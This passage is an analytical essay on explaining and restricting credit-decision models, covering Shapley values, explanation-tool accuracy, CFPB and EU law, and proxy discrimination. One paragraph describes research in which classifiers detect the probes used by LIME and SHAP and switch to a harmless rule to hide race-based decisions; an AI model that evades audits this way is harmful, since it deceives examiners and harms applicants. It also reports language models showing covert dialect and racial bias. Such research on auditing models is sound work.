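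Suppose the model predicts a 4% chance of default for an applicant with average values. Replacing that applicant's late payments with our applicant's raises the prediction by 1 percentage point. Her high debt alone would add 2 points, and her short credit history alone would add 6. Her address has no effect. The combination of late payments and high debt adds 6 points beyond their separate effects. Her prediction is 4 + 1 + 2 + 6 + 6 = 19%, and the lender refuses anyone at 13% or more.

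Some method has to divide the extra 15 points among the three factors, and the 6 points that belong jointly to late payments and debt are hard to divide. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned them into SHAP, a widely used family of explanation tools. The method starts from the average applicant and switches the inputs to the real applicant's values one at a time. It records how much each switch changes the prediction, then averages each input's changes over every possible order.

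Late payments add 1 point if they come before debt and 7 if they come after it. Each happens in half of the orders, so their Shapley value is 4. Debt adds 2 or 8, which averages to 5, and length of credit always adds 6. The three values sum to 15, as they should. In general, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

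where $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when the inputs in the group $S$ have the applicant's values and the others have the comparison values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the group $S$ comes before $i$. Twenty inputs have more than two billion billion orders, so tools either estimate the average from a sample or use shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

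Averaging over orders is a reasonable way to share out a joint effect, but it isn't the only one. A lender could also add each factor alone to the average applicant, or take the real applicant and reset one factor at a time to its average value. For this model, the three methods give:

| Method | Late payments | High debt | Short credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the factor alone to an average applicant | 1 | 2 | 6 |
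| Shapley value | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Reset the factor to average in her application | 7 | 8 | 6 |

Her top two reasons are short credit history and high debt according to Shapley values, but high debt and late payments according to the resetting method. All the numbers are correct and exact.

The ranking by Shapley value is also poor advice. If the lender reset only her credit history to average, it would still refuse her, because her prediction would fall only to 13%. Resetting either of the other factors would get her the loan, since the prediction would be 12% without the late payments and 11% without the high debt. The ranking therefore puts first the only factor that she couldn't fix on its own to get the loan, and puts last the one that may belong to a stranger.

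On the old scorecard, all three methods would agree, because the points add up. Shapley values that use all applicants as the comparison group would reproduce the commentary's second method, with shortfalls of 15, 32, 18 and 1. In that sense they generalise the older approach. They also have the same main weakness, because somebody still has to choose the comparison group.

Lenders face another choice when inputs are correlated. Suppose people with late payments also tend to move house often. One version of the method treats the inputs as if they varied independently, so it runs the model on combinations that hardly exist, such as someone with many late payments who rarely moves. Another version respects the correlation, but it can attribute part of the decision to address even though the model ignores address, because a short stay at an address is a sign of late payments. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian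 and colleagues (2020) describe this dilemma in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. It matters legally in lending because a notice that gave address as a reason would name a factor that had no effect on the decision, which is hard to reconcile with the commentary.

The commentary offers little help with these choices. The CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, a since-archived blog post, noted that the commentary's two methods for choosing reasons date from 1982 and that it was uncertain how they applied to AI models. A lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either method, but it can't easily check this for a model that doesn't assign points to each factor.

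A dishonest lender could also exploit the tools. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that decided real cases based on race. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions near a single case, and both LIME and SHAP query the complex model on artificial variations of that case. The classifiers could usually detect these variations and switch to a harmless rule, so the tools often reported the harmless factor as the most important one. A lender would have to do this on purpose, so the result isn't evidence about ordinary notices, but it means an examiner can't treat an explanation tool's output as proof that a model doesn't use race.

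### How well the tools work in lending

For an ordinary lender, the more pressing problem is whether its explanation tool describes the model accurately. Blattner, Stark and colleagues tested this in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), a study for the non-profit research organisation FinRegLab. They trained several credit models on records from a US credit bureau covering 2009 to 2017. The models ranged from a logistic regression, which is close to a traditional scorecard, to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. Seven technology companies then applied their explanation tools to the same models, and the researchers added some open-source ones.

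Nobody knows the correct reasons for a complex model's refusal, so the researchers tested explanation tools indirectly. If a tool attributes a refusal to certain inputs, the model should also refuse most other applicants with similar values for those inputs. Improving those inputs should also lower the predicted risk more than improving randomly chosen inputs, or inputs closely correlated with the ones the tool identified, would.

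Some tools passed both tests, even for the complex models, while others did no better than picking inputs at random. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models, so the choice of tool matters more for those models, where it is also hardest to check by eye.

The better tools also tended to agree with one another, though partly because of how the researchers counted agreement. A complex model may have separate inputs for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and two tools might identify different ones as the reason for a refusal. When the researchers grouped such inputs under "mortgage delinquency", most of the disagreement disappeared. A notice would probably use a broad phrase like that anyway, but it is less useful for finding a particular mistake. NCRC, a coalition of community groups, had already asked the CFPB in 2020 for guidance on notices that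 combine several related variables into one reason.

These results moderately support the premise that specified inputs keep working as models become more capable. A lender that picks a good tool and tests it can give reasons that are really related to the model's behaviour. But the results have important limits. The credit bureau had masked the names of some inputs, so the researchers couldn't study the last step, in which a lender turns inputs into the phrases on a notice. They also had no correct answers to compare with, so they could show that one tool was better than another or better than chance, but not that any tool had found the true principal reasons. The models were less refined than those lenders use, and all of them predicted from tables of credit data.

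Even a perfectly faithful tool leaves a further problem. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) argue that both kinds of explanation rest on assumptions that people rarely state. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as earning $5,000 more.

One assumption is that each input corresponds to an action a person can take. Our applicant can't directly change her debt-to-income ratio. She can take a better-paid job, but if the model also counts time with the same employer, the move may lower her score. Another assumption is that the data can show which changes are comparable. A lender might treat a typical-sized rise in income and a typical-sized fall in debt as equally hard, although one may be easy for her and the other impossible. Following the advice can also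 affect other parts of her life. Closing a credit card, for example, could hurt her in an emergency. And if the lender retrains its model, the advice may be out of date by the time she has followed it.

A lender could tailor its explanation to a refused applicant by asking more about her circumstances, but that would intrude further into her life. If it doesn't ask, it has to guess what is useful to her. Barocas and colleagues point out that either way the lender gains power over her, because it chooses which few facts to disclose from many equally accurate ones. Fixing the inputs in advance limits this power but doesn't remove it.

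### Models that need no separate explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues against using explanation tools at all, because an explanation of a complex model must be wrong some of the time. If it matched the model in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and the lender could use it instead. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of applicants misdescribes it for the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

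An interpretable model, such as a scorecard or a short list of if-then rules, is one whose workings people can follow directly. Rudin thinks the common belief that such models predict less well is mostly a myth when the data are a table of meaningful inputs. There are often a great many models with nearly the same accuracy, so she thinks at least one of them is probably simple.

One of Rudin's best examples comes from consumer credit. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO and several universities ran a competition to explain complex models of home equity credit lines, using data on about 10,000 applicants with 23 inputs each. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead of explaining a complex one. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (Rudin and Radin, 2019) reports that it was about as accurate as the best complex models on those data.

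The argument is strong for a lender that already has 23 well-prepared inputs, but weaker for a large lender with thousands of inputs and millions of past loans, where a small gain in accuracy can mean many more approvals at the same default rate. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more computation and more knowledge of the field to build. She also notes that companies can profit from keeping a complicated model secret, so the market may produce too few simple ones.

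Interpretability doesn't determine which reasons to give, either. The four-factor scorecard is as interpretable as a model can be, and it still produced two different notices. But an interpretable model does let the applicant, or an adviser helping her, check the answer. US law doesn't give her the right to see the scorecard, but if the lender published it, she could see all her points, work out what it would take to gain 85 more, and notice that her points for payment history were suspiciously low.

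Her approach also needs inputs that mean something to a person. An agent reading web pages and letters has text rather than a table, and nobody has yet built a model that reads free text as well as a large language model and is as easy to follow as a scorecard. The agent can write an explanation of its recommendation, but that explanation is another output, so the lender would have to test whether it matches what drove the recommendation.

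### The withdrawn circulars

For some years, lenders asked whether they could use models they couldn't explain. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB answered that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. In an endnote, the agency added that tools which explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for some models.

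A second circular, 2023-03, dealt with the checklist of common reasons on the CFPB's sample forms. Lenders had got used to ticking the nearest box, but the CFPB warned that they couldn't do this if that box was inaccurate or too general. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, the lender probably couldn't tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". A lender that cut a credit limit because of where a customer shopped would probably need to give more detail than "purchasing history".

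The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the 67 guidance documents that the agency withdrew on May 12, 2025. On the agency's website, a banner on the archived blog post still refers readers to Circular 2022-03 for the correct position.

The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from July 21, 2026, but the duty to give specific reasons did not change. Congress wrote that duty into the statute, and Regulation B and its commentary still require the reasons to be accurate. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the new rule, lists the rule's three major changes, which remove liability for unequal results alone, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists the same three, and neither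 list includes a change to the notice.

Without the circulars, a lender could try to argue that "actually considered or scored" requires only its best estimate of the reasons when a model is too complex to explain. That argument seems weak because the circular's main conclusion followed fairly directly from a statute that makes no exception for complicated methods. The endnote on validation is a greater loss, because neither the statute nor the commentary describes how accurate an explanation tool must be, and the FinRegLab tests suggest that lenders can easily buy a bad one.

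Bank regulators haven't filled this gap. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports a complaint by the advocacy group Better Markets that the OCC's November framework doesn't address models that reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The group also wants applicants to be guaranteed an explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. Applicants formally have something close to that already, but they lack a current federal standard for judging whether the explanation is accurate, and an agency that appears keen to enforce one.

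Colorado will soon go further than federal law in one respect. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks must disclose when they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show a refused customer all the data the AI used, and provide a way to correct inaccuracies. The state has also adopted rules that count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, as *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported this week. Showing all the data avoids the problem of choosing two reasons out of four, and our applicant would see the stranger's missed payment whichever method the lender preferred. But the full data is less helpful for understanding the decision, especially if an agent has collected three hundred pages about her. A lender could comply without specifying any inputs in advance,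 as long as it recorded what the agent used.

### The European right to an explanation

European law requires a company to do more than name the factors behind a decision. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. CK asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to receive for certain automated decisions.

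The answers she received explained the refusal badly. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the actual profiling had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law, and another court then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to provide.

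The Court held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. The main purpose is to let her express her point of view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to suffice. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

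This kind of counterfactual would be more useful to our applicant than a list of factors. With the complex model, the lender could tell her that an average payment record would have lowered her risk to 12% and got her the loan. If the late payment isn't hers, she would know that the error decided her case. The objections of Barocas and colleagues still apply, because the lender could equally well have told her about her debt and not mentioned the payments.

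Companies can't avoid the duty by claiming that their model is a trade secret. They must submit the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. This partly solves the problem that people can't verify the notice they receive, since an independent body can examine the model even when they can't. A court-appointed expert in CK's case wanted to go further and give her a list of other scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check for consistency.

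The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas the American notice applies even when a loan officer decides alone. The Court has read the GDPR provision broadly. In an earlier case, it treated an agency's credit score as a decision where the score played a determining role in what the lender did. But if an employee gives serious independent thought to an AI agent's recommendation, the right may not apply.

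Two newer laws reduce that gap. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, whose provisions have applied since November 20, 2026, gives consumers rights whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), these rights let consumers request human intervention, a review of the decision, and a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. The blog also reports an argument by three German researchers that popular explanation methods can't reveal whether a decision was wrong. For example, an explanation tool can accurately show that the missed payment raised her predicted risk, but not that the payment was a stranger's.

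Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for assessing creditworthiness and recruiting staff. The person affected can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention inputs or factors, so an employer could in principle satisfy it by describing the evidence an agent found. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it probably adds less in consumer credit than in hiring. A recruiter who rejects a candidate after weighing an AI system's ranking against her own view may fall outside the GDPR's rule but would still owe the candidate an explanation under Article 86.

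## Whether a fixed list controls what a capable model relies on

A list of inputs controls what a lender gives a model, but not necessarily what the model works out from those inputs. In 2019 a man complained that his Apple Card had a credit limit twenty times as high as his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". New York's financial regulator later investigated and found no unlawful discrimination, but *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) treats the reply as typical of an approach that no longer works. If this is right, the third premise of the case for specified inputs (that they keep working as models become more capable) is false for at least one of the five tests, excluding forbidden grounds.

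### Two harmless-looking inputs

Suppose a lender is allowed to ask applicants whether they have a store card and whether they rent their home. Suppose also that applicants have a certain forbidden trait exactly when their two answers differ.

| Store card | Rents | Share of applicants | Forbidden trait | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | No | 4% |
| Yes | No | 25% | Yes | 12% |
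| No | Yes | 25% | Yes | 12% |
| No | No | 25% | No | 4% |

Half of the people with a store card have the trait, and so do half of the people without one. The same is true of renting. A reviewer who screens the inputs one at a time will find that neither correlates with the trait, and will approve both. A scorecard that adds up points is also harmless here. The default rate is 8% whichever answer someone gives to either question, so neither answer would earn points and everyone would get the same score.

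A more flexible model can consider the two answers together. People whose answers differ default three times as often as the others, so if the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, it will refuse everyone with the trait and nobody else. The list is the same as before, so whether it keeps a forbidden trait out of a decision depends partly on how well the model can combine the inputs on it.

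Screening pairs of inputs doesn't solve the problem, because a trait can depend on three inputs together. For example, the trait could be present whenever an odd number of three yes/no inputs are "yes", and then no single input or pair would be related to it. A model with 40 inputs has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and a model with 2,000 inputs has about 1.3 billion groups of three.

Exact cases like these must be very rare. It is much more common for many weak clues to add up, which even a simple model can exploit. Suppose that people with the trait differ from everyone else by $d$ standard deviations on average on each of $n$ inputs, and that within each group the inputs are independent and follow a bell curve. The usual measure of how well the inputs together separate the groups is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". If someone picks one person at random from each group,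 the AUC is the chance that the model gives the higher score to the person with the trait, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Here it equals

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(d\sqrt{n/2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $d$ is 0.2 and half the population has the trait, each input has a correlation of only about 0.1 with it, which few reviewers would worry about. One such input gives an AUC of 0.56, but 40 give 0.81 and 400 give more than 0.99. Real inputs overlap a lot, so the total rises more slowly than this.

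A reviewer can look for both problems at once by training a second model to guess the trait from the whole list. In the store-card example it would guess right every time. But the reviewer needs to know who has the trait, and a US car lender generally may not ask its applicants about race or religion. (Lenders and regulators often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead.)

### A simulated mortgage lender

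Mortgage lenders record this kind of information, which is one reason Gillis chose mortgages for her experiments. Her data come from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which took applications made in 1990 and added details of the applicants' finances, jobs and properties. The dataset has about 3,000 applications, with some 40 variables each.

The data show whether a lender approved each application but not whether the borrower later defaulted, so she simulated the defaults. She fitted a model that predicted approval from about fifty characteristics, excluding race and ethnicity. She used it to estimate each borrower's chance of default, scaled the estimates to match real default rates, and randomly assigned each borrower a default or a repayment using those probabilities. Her hypothetical lender trained its own model on 2,000 borrowers, and she tested it on another 2,000. In most experiments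 the lender used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

Her clearest result, which doesn't depend on the simulated defaults, came from removing one protected trait at a time and predicting it from the remaining variables. The AUC was 0.84 for age (whether the applicant was above or below the median for the Boston area) and 0.90 for marital status. A lender that deleted either column would still have most of the information that column held.

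These figures may be somewhat too high for a lender that obeys the law. Because Gillis removed only one trait at a time, the model that predicted marital status could apparently still use the applicant's age and sex. Mortgage files also reveal marital status unusually well, since couples often apply together. But nearly all the variables are traditional, and she expects a lender with data on shopping or phone use to predict such traits even more accurately.

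A model that can recover a trait will use it to predict default only if the trait improves the prediction. Gillis separates two situations. Race may predict default only because it correlates with something the lender can't see, such as wealth, and then better data on wealth should make race less useful. Other traits may affect default directly. For example, an older borrower is more likely to die before repaying, and the law still restricts how lenders use age. In that situation, more data and a better model only make the trait easier to recover. So greater capability probably makes forbidden traits harder to exclude when they are directly linked to repayment, but not necessarily otherwise.

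In another experiment, Gillis removed race and the ten variables most strongly correlated with it. The gap between the median predicted risks of white and non-white borrowers narrowed but didn't close, and it narrowed partly because the model had less information to tell any two borrowers apart. She concludes that each input's correlation with race doesn't capture how inputs combine.

That seems right, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the model reconstructed race. She left race out when she generated the defaults, so it had no direct effect on them, and much of the remaining gap may come from differences in things like debt. The experiment is mostly about unequal results, which are a separate problem from reliance on a forbidden trait.

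She also argues that ordinary loan variables predict whether a borrower is Black better than zip codes do, although zip codes are the classic example of a proxy. The article describes the loan variables as more accurate but reports an AUC of 0.79 for them and 0.86 for zip codes, so the labels may be swapped. Either way, both predict race far better than chance, and a lender that stopped using zip codes would still have plenty of information about race.

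Excluding a trait can even widen the gap between groups. In a stylised example from Gillis, ability is equally common among white and minority applicants, and able people default less. The lender sees only whether someone went to college, and discrimination in admissions has kept many able minority applicants out. Without race as an input, a model treats everyone who missed college alike, so it overestimates the risk of the minority applicants among them. If race is included, the model can learn that missing college is weaker evidence of low ability for minority applicants. Using such a model would probably be illegal, but the example shows why a regulator can't assume that fewer inputs mean fairer results.

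Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, had used the same kind of simulation and also found that restricting inputs can increase pricing gaps. But they point out an advantage of lists, which is that a lender can guarantee that an algorithm never received an input, whereas nobody can guarantee that a loan officer who met the applicant ignored what he saw.

### Banning proxies and approving inputs

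One way to stop other inputs from standing in for race is to ban them too. In 2019 the US housing department proposed letting a lender defend its algorithm by showing that none of the factors was a substitute or close proxy for a protected group, though it dropped the provision the next year. The store card and the question about renting would both have passed this test. A model bill by the scholars Hurley and Adebayo would catch more proxies, because it also covers combinations of data points that correlate highly with a protected trait. But a regulator who enforced it strictly would have to ban much of what mortgage lenders have always used, since those variables together predict race quite well.

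People also disagree about what a proxy is, and *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes the definition as far from obvious. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) offers one of the more useful definitions, which considers why an input helps the company as well as how strongly it correlates with a trait. Using an input is proxy discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group and is useful at least partly because of its link with the forbidden trait. Prince's 2020 presentation, *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of a car insurer that learns that someone shops at a men's clothing store. This may predict claims, but only because it reveals the customer's gender. Missed payments may also be more common in some groups than in others, but they would help predict default even if everybody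 belonged to the same group.

The definition is harder to apply to an input that is useful for both reasons. Gillis gives zip codes as an example, since they reveal something about race but also about local house prices, which affect default. Usually nobody can separate the two kinds of information.

One remedy Prince and Schwarcz suggest is a list of permitted inputs for insurers, much like the one California already has for car insurance. Approving inputs doesn't stop a model from combining them, and a regulator who considered them separately would approve both the store card and renting. But a permitted list is usually short, and its length may matter more than the approval. A scorecard with four inputs, each divided into five bands, can distinguish only 625 kinds of applicant. An analyst who knows which borrowers have the trait can check whether any of the 625 consists mostly of people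 with it. Forty yes/no inputs allow about a trillion kinds, far more than there are borrowers. A short list of coarse inputs therefore controls even a very capable model reasonably well, but a long list doesn't, even if a regulator approved every item.

Gillis's main objection is that nobody has a good criterion for approving inputs. If the criterion is whether an input predicts default, the algorithm can identify such inputs better than the regulator can. If the regulator approves only inputs that lenders have traditionally used, the list excludes people without a traditional credit record, and Black and Hispanic Americans are more likely than white Americans to lack one. The regulator could also ask whether an input fits an economic theory of how people repay loans, but Gillis doubts that anyone has a complete theory. For example, research on microfinance suggests that people repay more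 reliably when their neighbours can see them do it, which ordinary theories of household budgets leave out.

### The input accountability test

The most developed proposal for vetting inputs, the input accountability test, uses a theory of loan repayment. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues derive the test in *Algorithmic Accountability* from a 1977 Supreme Court case, *Dothard v. Rawlinson*. A prison system wanted strong guards but couldn't observe strength directly, so it set minimum heights and weights. The Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement but rejected the use of height and weight to measure it. If men are taller on average than equally strong women, a height rule penalises women for something other than a lack of strength.

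The lending version has two steps. The analyst first takes an input $x$, such as the age of the applicant's phone, and uses a regression on past borrowers to find the part of it that legitimate measures of creditworthiness explain:

$$x_i = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1\,\text{income}_i + \alpha_2\,\text{credit score}_i + \alpha_3\,\text{wealth}_i + \alpha_4\,\text{debt}_i + \dots + \varepsilon_i$$

The remainder, $\varepsilon_i$, is the part of the input that has nothing to do with those measures. The analyst then checks whether that remainder differs between groups:

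$$\varepsilon_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{group}_i + u_i$$

$\text{group}_i$ is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else. The input passes if $\beta_1$ is zero. Otherwise, the lender cannot use it, even if it makes predictions more accurate. An input can still pass when one group does much worse on it, as long as income, debt and the other legitimate measures fully account for the difference.

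Gillis expects few traditional inputs to survive so strict a test, and thinks lenders might have to stop tailoring prices to borrowers altogether. The results in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* (2020) suggest otherwise. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues applied the test to a European consumer lender with 124 variables. They always kept the basic financial ones, chose 37 others that predicted default well and made intuitive sense, and tested these for gender. Only three failed, and dropping them lowered the AUC for predicting default very slightly, from 0.7434 to 0.7409.

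This is encouraging, but it covers only one lender and one trait, and the researchers had already excluded variables that didn't make sense. More inputs would probably fail a test for race in the United States, because lenders rarely know applicants' wealth, which differs greatly between racial groups. An input that partly tracks wealth would leave a remainder that correlates with race, so it would fail even though wealth is a legitimate consideration.

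Another weakness of the test is that it examines inputs one at a time, so the store card and renting would both pass as long as they were also unrelated to income and the other measures. A new input, "the two answers differ", would fail, but an analyst would have to think of creating it. The 2020 paper lists interactions among inputs as one of the challenges in using the test. Sample size is another. With millions of borrowers, almost every input will show some detectable difference between groups, so someone has to decide how large a difference is too large. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on an input's power as a proxy.

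The test also treats the legitimate measures as accurate. If credit scores underrate people who have always paid their rent on time, the first regression counts that bias as part of creditworthiness. Bartlett and colleagues accept this, and argue that fairness is different from compliance with discrimination law. But their reading of the law relies on liability for unequal results, which the CFPB has since removed from its credit rules. Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) describes how features of the earlier rules shaped lenders' efforts to reduce discrimination, so lenders may well do less of this kind of testing now.

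A different remedy uses the forbidden trait deliberately. Prince and Schwarcz propose that companies use statistical models that isolate how much the other variables predict on their own. In a common version, the lender includes the trait when it trains the model, so that other inputs don't stand in for it, and then scores every applicant as if they had the same average value of the trait. In the store-card example, a simple additive model would attribute the whole difference in default to the trait and predict an 8% default rate for everyone. A more flexible model might attribute the difference to the combination of answers instead, and the data couldn't show which was correct. Bartlett and colleagues object on legal grounds, because they read *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case about a promotion test for firefighters, as forbidding the use of a protected trait even to correct a bias.

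### Letters, photographs and bank statements

The inputs so far have been narrow facts, but a lender could also approve "bank statements" as a single item. Our applicant's statements might show a monthly donation to a church, a benefit payment from the state, a purchase of maternity clothes and a regular transfer to relatives in Mexico. That one item would cover her religion, her income from public assistance and possibly her national origin. A photograph of the car she wants to trade in might show her house and her neighbours' houses. If the lender lets her explain a missed payment in her own words, she could mention her late husband or the year she left school, and her way of writing could reveal more than she meant.

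This mattered less with older models, which couldn't use a letter until somebody had turned it into numbers. Language models can read the whole letter. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested whether language models could infer traits such as age, sex, location, income and relationship status from the public comments of 520 Reddit users. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, a person complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and the model infers that they live in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn. The score covers only traits that human labellers were fairly sure about, so it doesn't mean that 85% of people reveal these traits in their comments. But the models still inferred many traits after a commercial tool had removed the obvious personal details, and today's models are far more capable.

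Models can also react to a trait that nobody states. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models texts in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched the writers of the African American English texts with less prestigious jobs, although the texts never mentioned race. An employer that removed race from its application forms but let a model read cover letters could unknowingly let dialect affect its decisions in the same way.

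The evidence on loan decisions is a little more reassuring. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, gave several companies' models real mortgage applications with varied races and credit scores. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. When the researchers told the model to make unbiased decisions, the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates shrank. But these applications stated the applicant's race, so the model could easily disregard it. An instruction may not work as well when only a person's wording hints at their race. Hofmann and colleagues found that training with human feedback made models express more positive views of Black people when asked directly, but didn't remove their prejudice against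 the dialect.

A list that contains an item like "applicant's letter" is a list of approved sources. The approval covers whatever applicants write, so a reviewer can't say in advance what the model will know about them. A lender could narrow the input by having a clerk or another model reduce each letter to a few named facts before the deciding model receives anything.

### What the list still does for the applicant

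Gillis criticizes the use of input lists to prevent discrimination. Her experiments don't examine whether applicants can find out why a lender refused them or get mistakes corrected. Someone could accept nearly everything in her article and still want input lists for those purposes.

The store-card example gives this defence considerable support. Suppose our applicant owns her home, and her credit file shows a store card that belongs to a stranger. The flexible model predicts a 12% risk, and the lender refuses her. The average prediction is 8%, and it stays at 8% if the model is given only the card or only her home ownership. It rises to 12% when the model is given both, so a Shapley calculation assigns 2 of the 4 extra points to each input, and the notice lists both. She sees that the card isn't hers and disputes it. Once the lender removes it, her predicted risk drops to 4% and she gets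 the loan, even though the model is sorting people by a forbidden trait.

The reasons in the notice are accurate in the sense that matters to the CFPB, because the model did score both factors. But neither the applicant nor a court could learn from them that the two factors matter only because together they reveal the trait. If the model relied on hundreds of weak clues instead, the notice would name the two or three that moved her score most, and the trait's role would be even harder to detect.

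Review before use still works in part. A validator who changes the store-card answer and holds the other input constant will find that having a card raises the predicted risk of homeowners and lowers that of renters. This is odd enough to investigate, but the validator would need data on the trait to explain it. The list does not affect whether an identifiable company is responsible for the decision.

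So the third premise is too broad. As models improve, specified inputs can still support corrections and much of the review, but they don't reliably exclude forbidden grounds once the list is long. A lender or regulator who treats the list as proof that a model doesn't rely on race will be wrong, and more so as models get better. Gillis would have regulators test outcomes instead, which addresses this failure but wouldn't help our applicant discover the stranger's store card.

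The defence is also much weaker for open-ended inputs. "Information in your bank statements" is hardly a reason anyone can act on. If a model infers from the tone of a letter that an applicant is unreliable, her file contains no entry she could dispute.

### The price in accuracy

A lender that keeps to a list gives up whatever the other evidence would have told it. Write $A(m, E)$ for how accurately a model of capability $m$ predicts default from all the evidence available, and $A(m, L)$ for how accurately it does so from the list. The cost of the list is

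$$C(m) = A(m, E) - A(m, L)$$

As models improve, predictions from the fixed list and from the wider evidence can both become more accurate at first, but the fixed list limits how accurate its predictions can get. With the scorecard that distinguishes 625 kinds of applicant, the best possible prediction for each person is the true default rate for their kind. Once a model has estimated those 625 rates well, better modelling can't help. The wider evidence also has a limit, but it is usually much higher, particularly if the evidence includes text that earlier models couldn't read. The accuracy lost by using only the fixed list therefore tends to grow as models become more capable.

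Gillis compared a model that used all her variables except race with one limited to income, debt-to-income ratio and features of the loan. The limited model predicted default less accurately, which was almost inevitable because she had generated the defaults from about fifty characteristics. The result confirms that limiting the inputs reduces accuracy, but it can't be used to estimate how much accuracy would be lost on real loans.

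Some of the research she cites does use real borrowers. One study of a furniture website found that simple facts like a customer's device and operating system predicted default slightly better than a credit bureau score, and that combining the two worked better than either alone. The CFPB reported in 2019 that one lender's model, which used non-traditional data and machine learning, approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower.

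The loss affects some people more than others. By the CFPB's count, 26 million American adults had no credit record in 2010, and another 19 million had records too thin or too old to score. A list of traditional credit data provides little information about any of them. Even among people with scores, *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for others. Lenders may refuse reliable borrowers in these groups because of the list. More evidence and better models don't help everyone, though. In another study that Gillis discusses, machine learning slightly narrowed the racial gap in mortgage approvals but widened the gap in interest rates.

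Limiting a model to a fixed list sometimes reduces its accuracy only slightly. The extra evidence may mostly repeat what is already on the list, as seems to have happened with the European lender that lost three inputs and hardly any accuracy. This probably also explains why Rudin's interpretable model did about as well as complex ones with the same 23 inputs, since a more capable model may have little left to extract from a table of well-chosen facts. Much of what makes people default, such as illness or job loss, also happens after they get the loan, and no amount of evidence about the applicant would reveal it in advance.

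Extra evidence can also become less predictive once people know a model uses it. Gillis notes that an algorithm may use the type of phone someone owns, although buying a different phone wouldn't change anyone's ability to repay. If applicants learned about this, some would borrow a better phone to apply, and the lender's predictions would get worse. A list of facts that are hard to fake, such as years of payments, should be less vulnerable to this.

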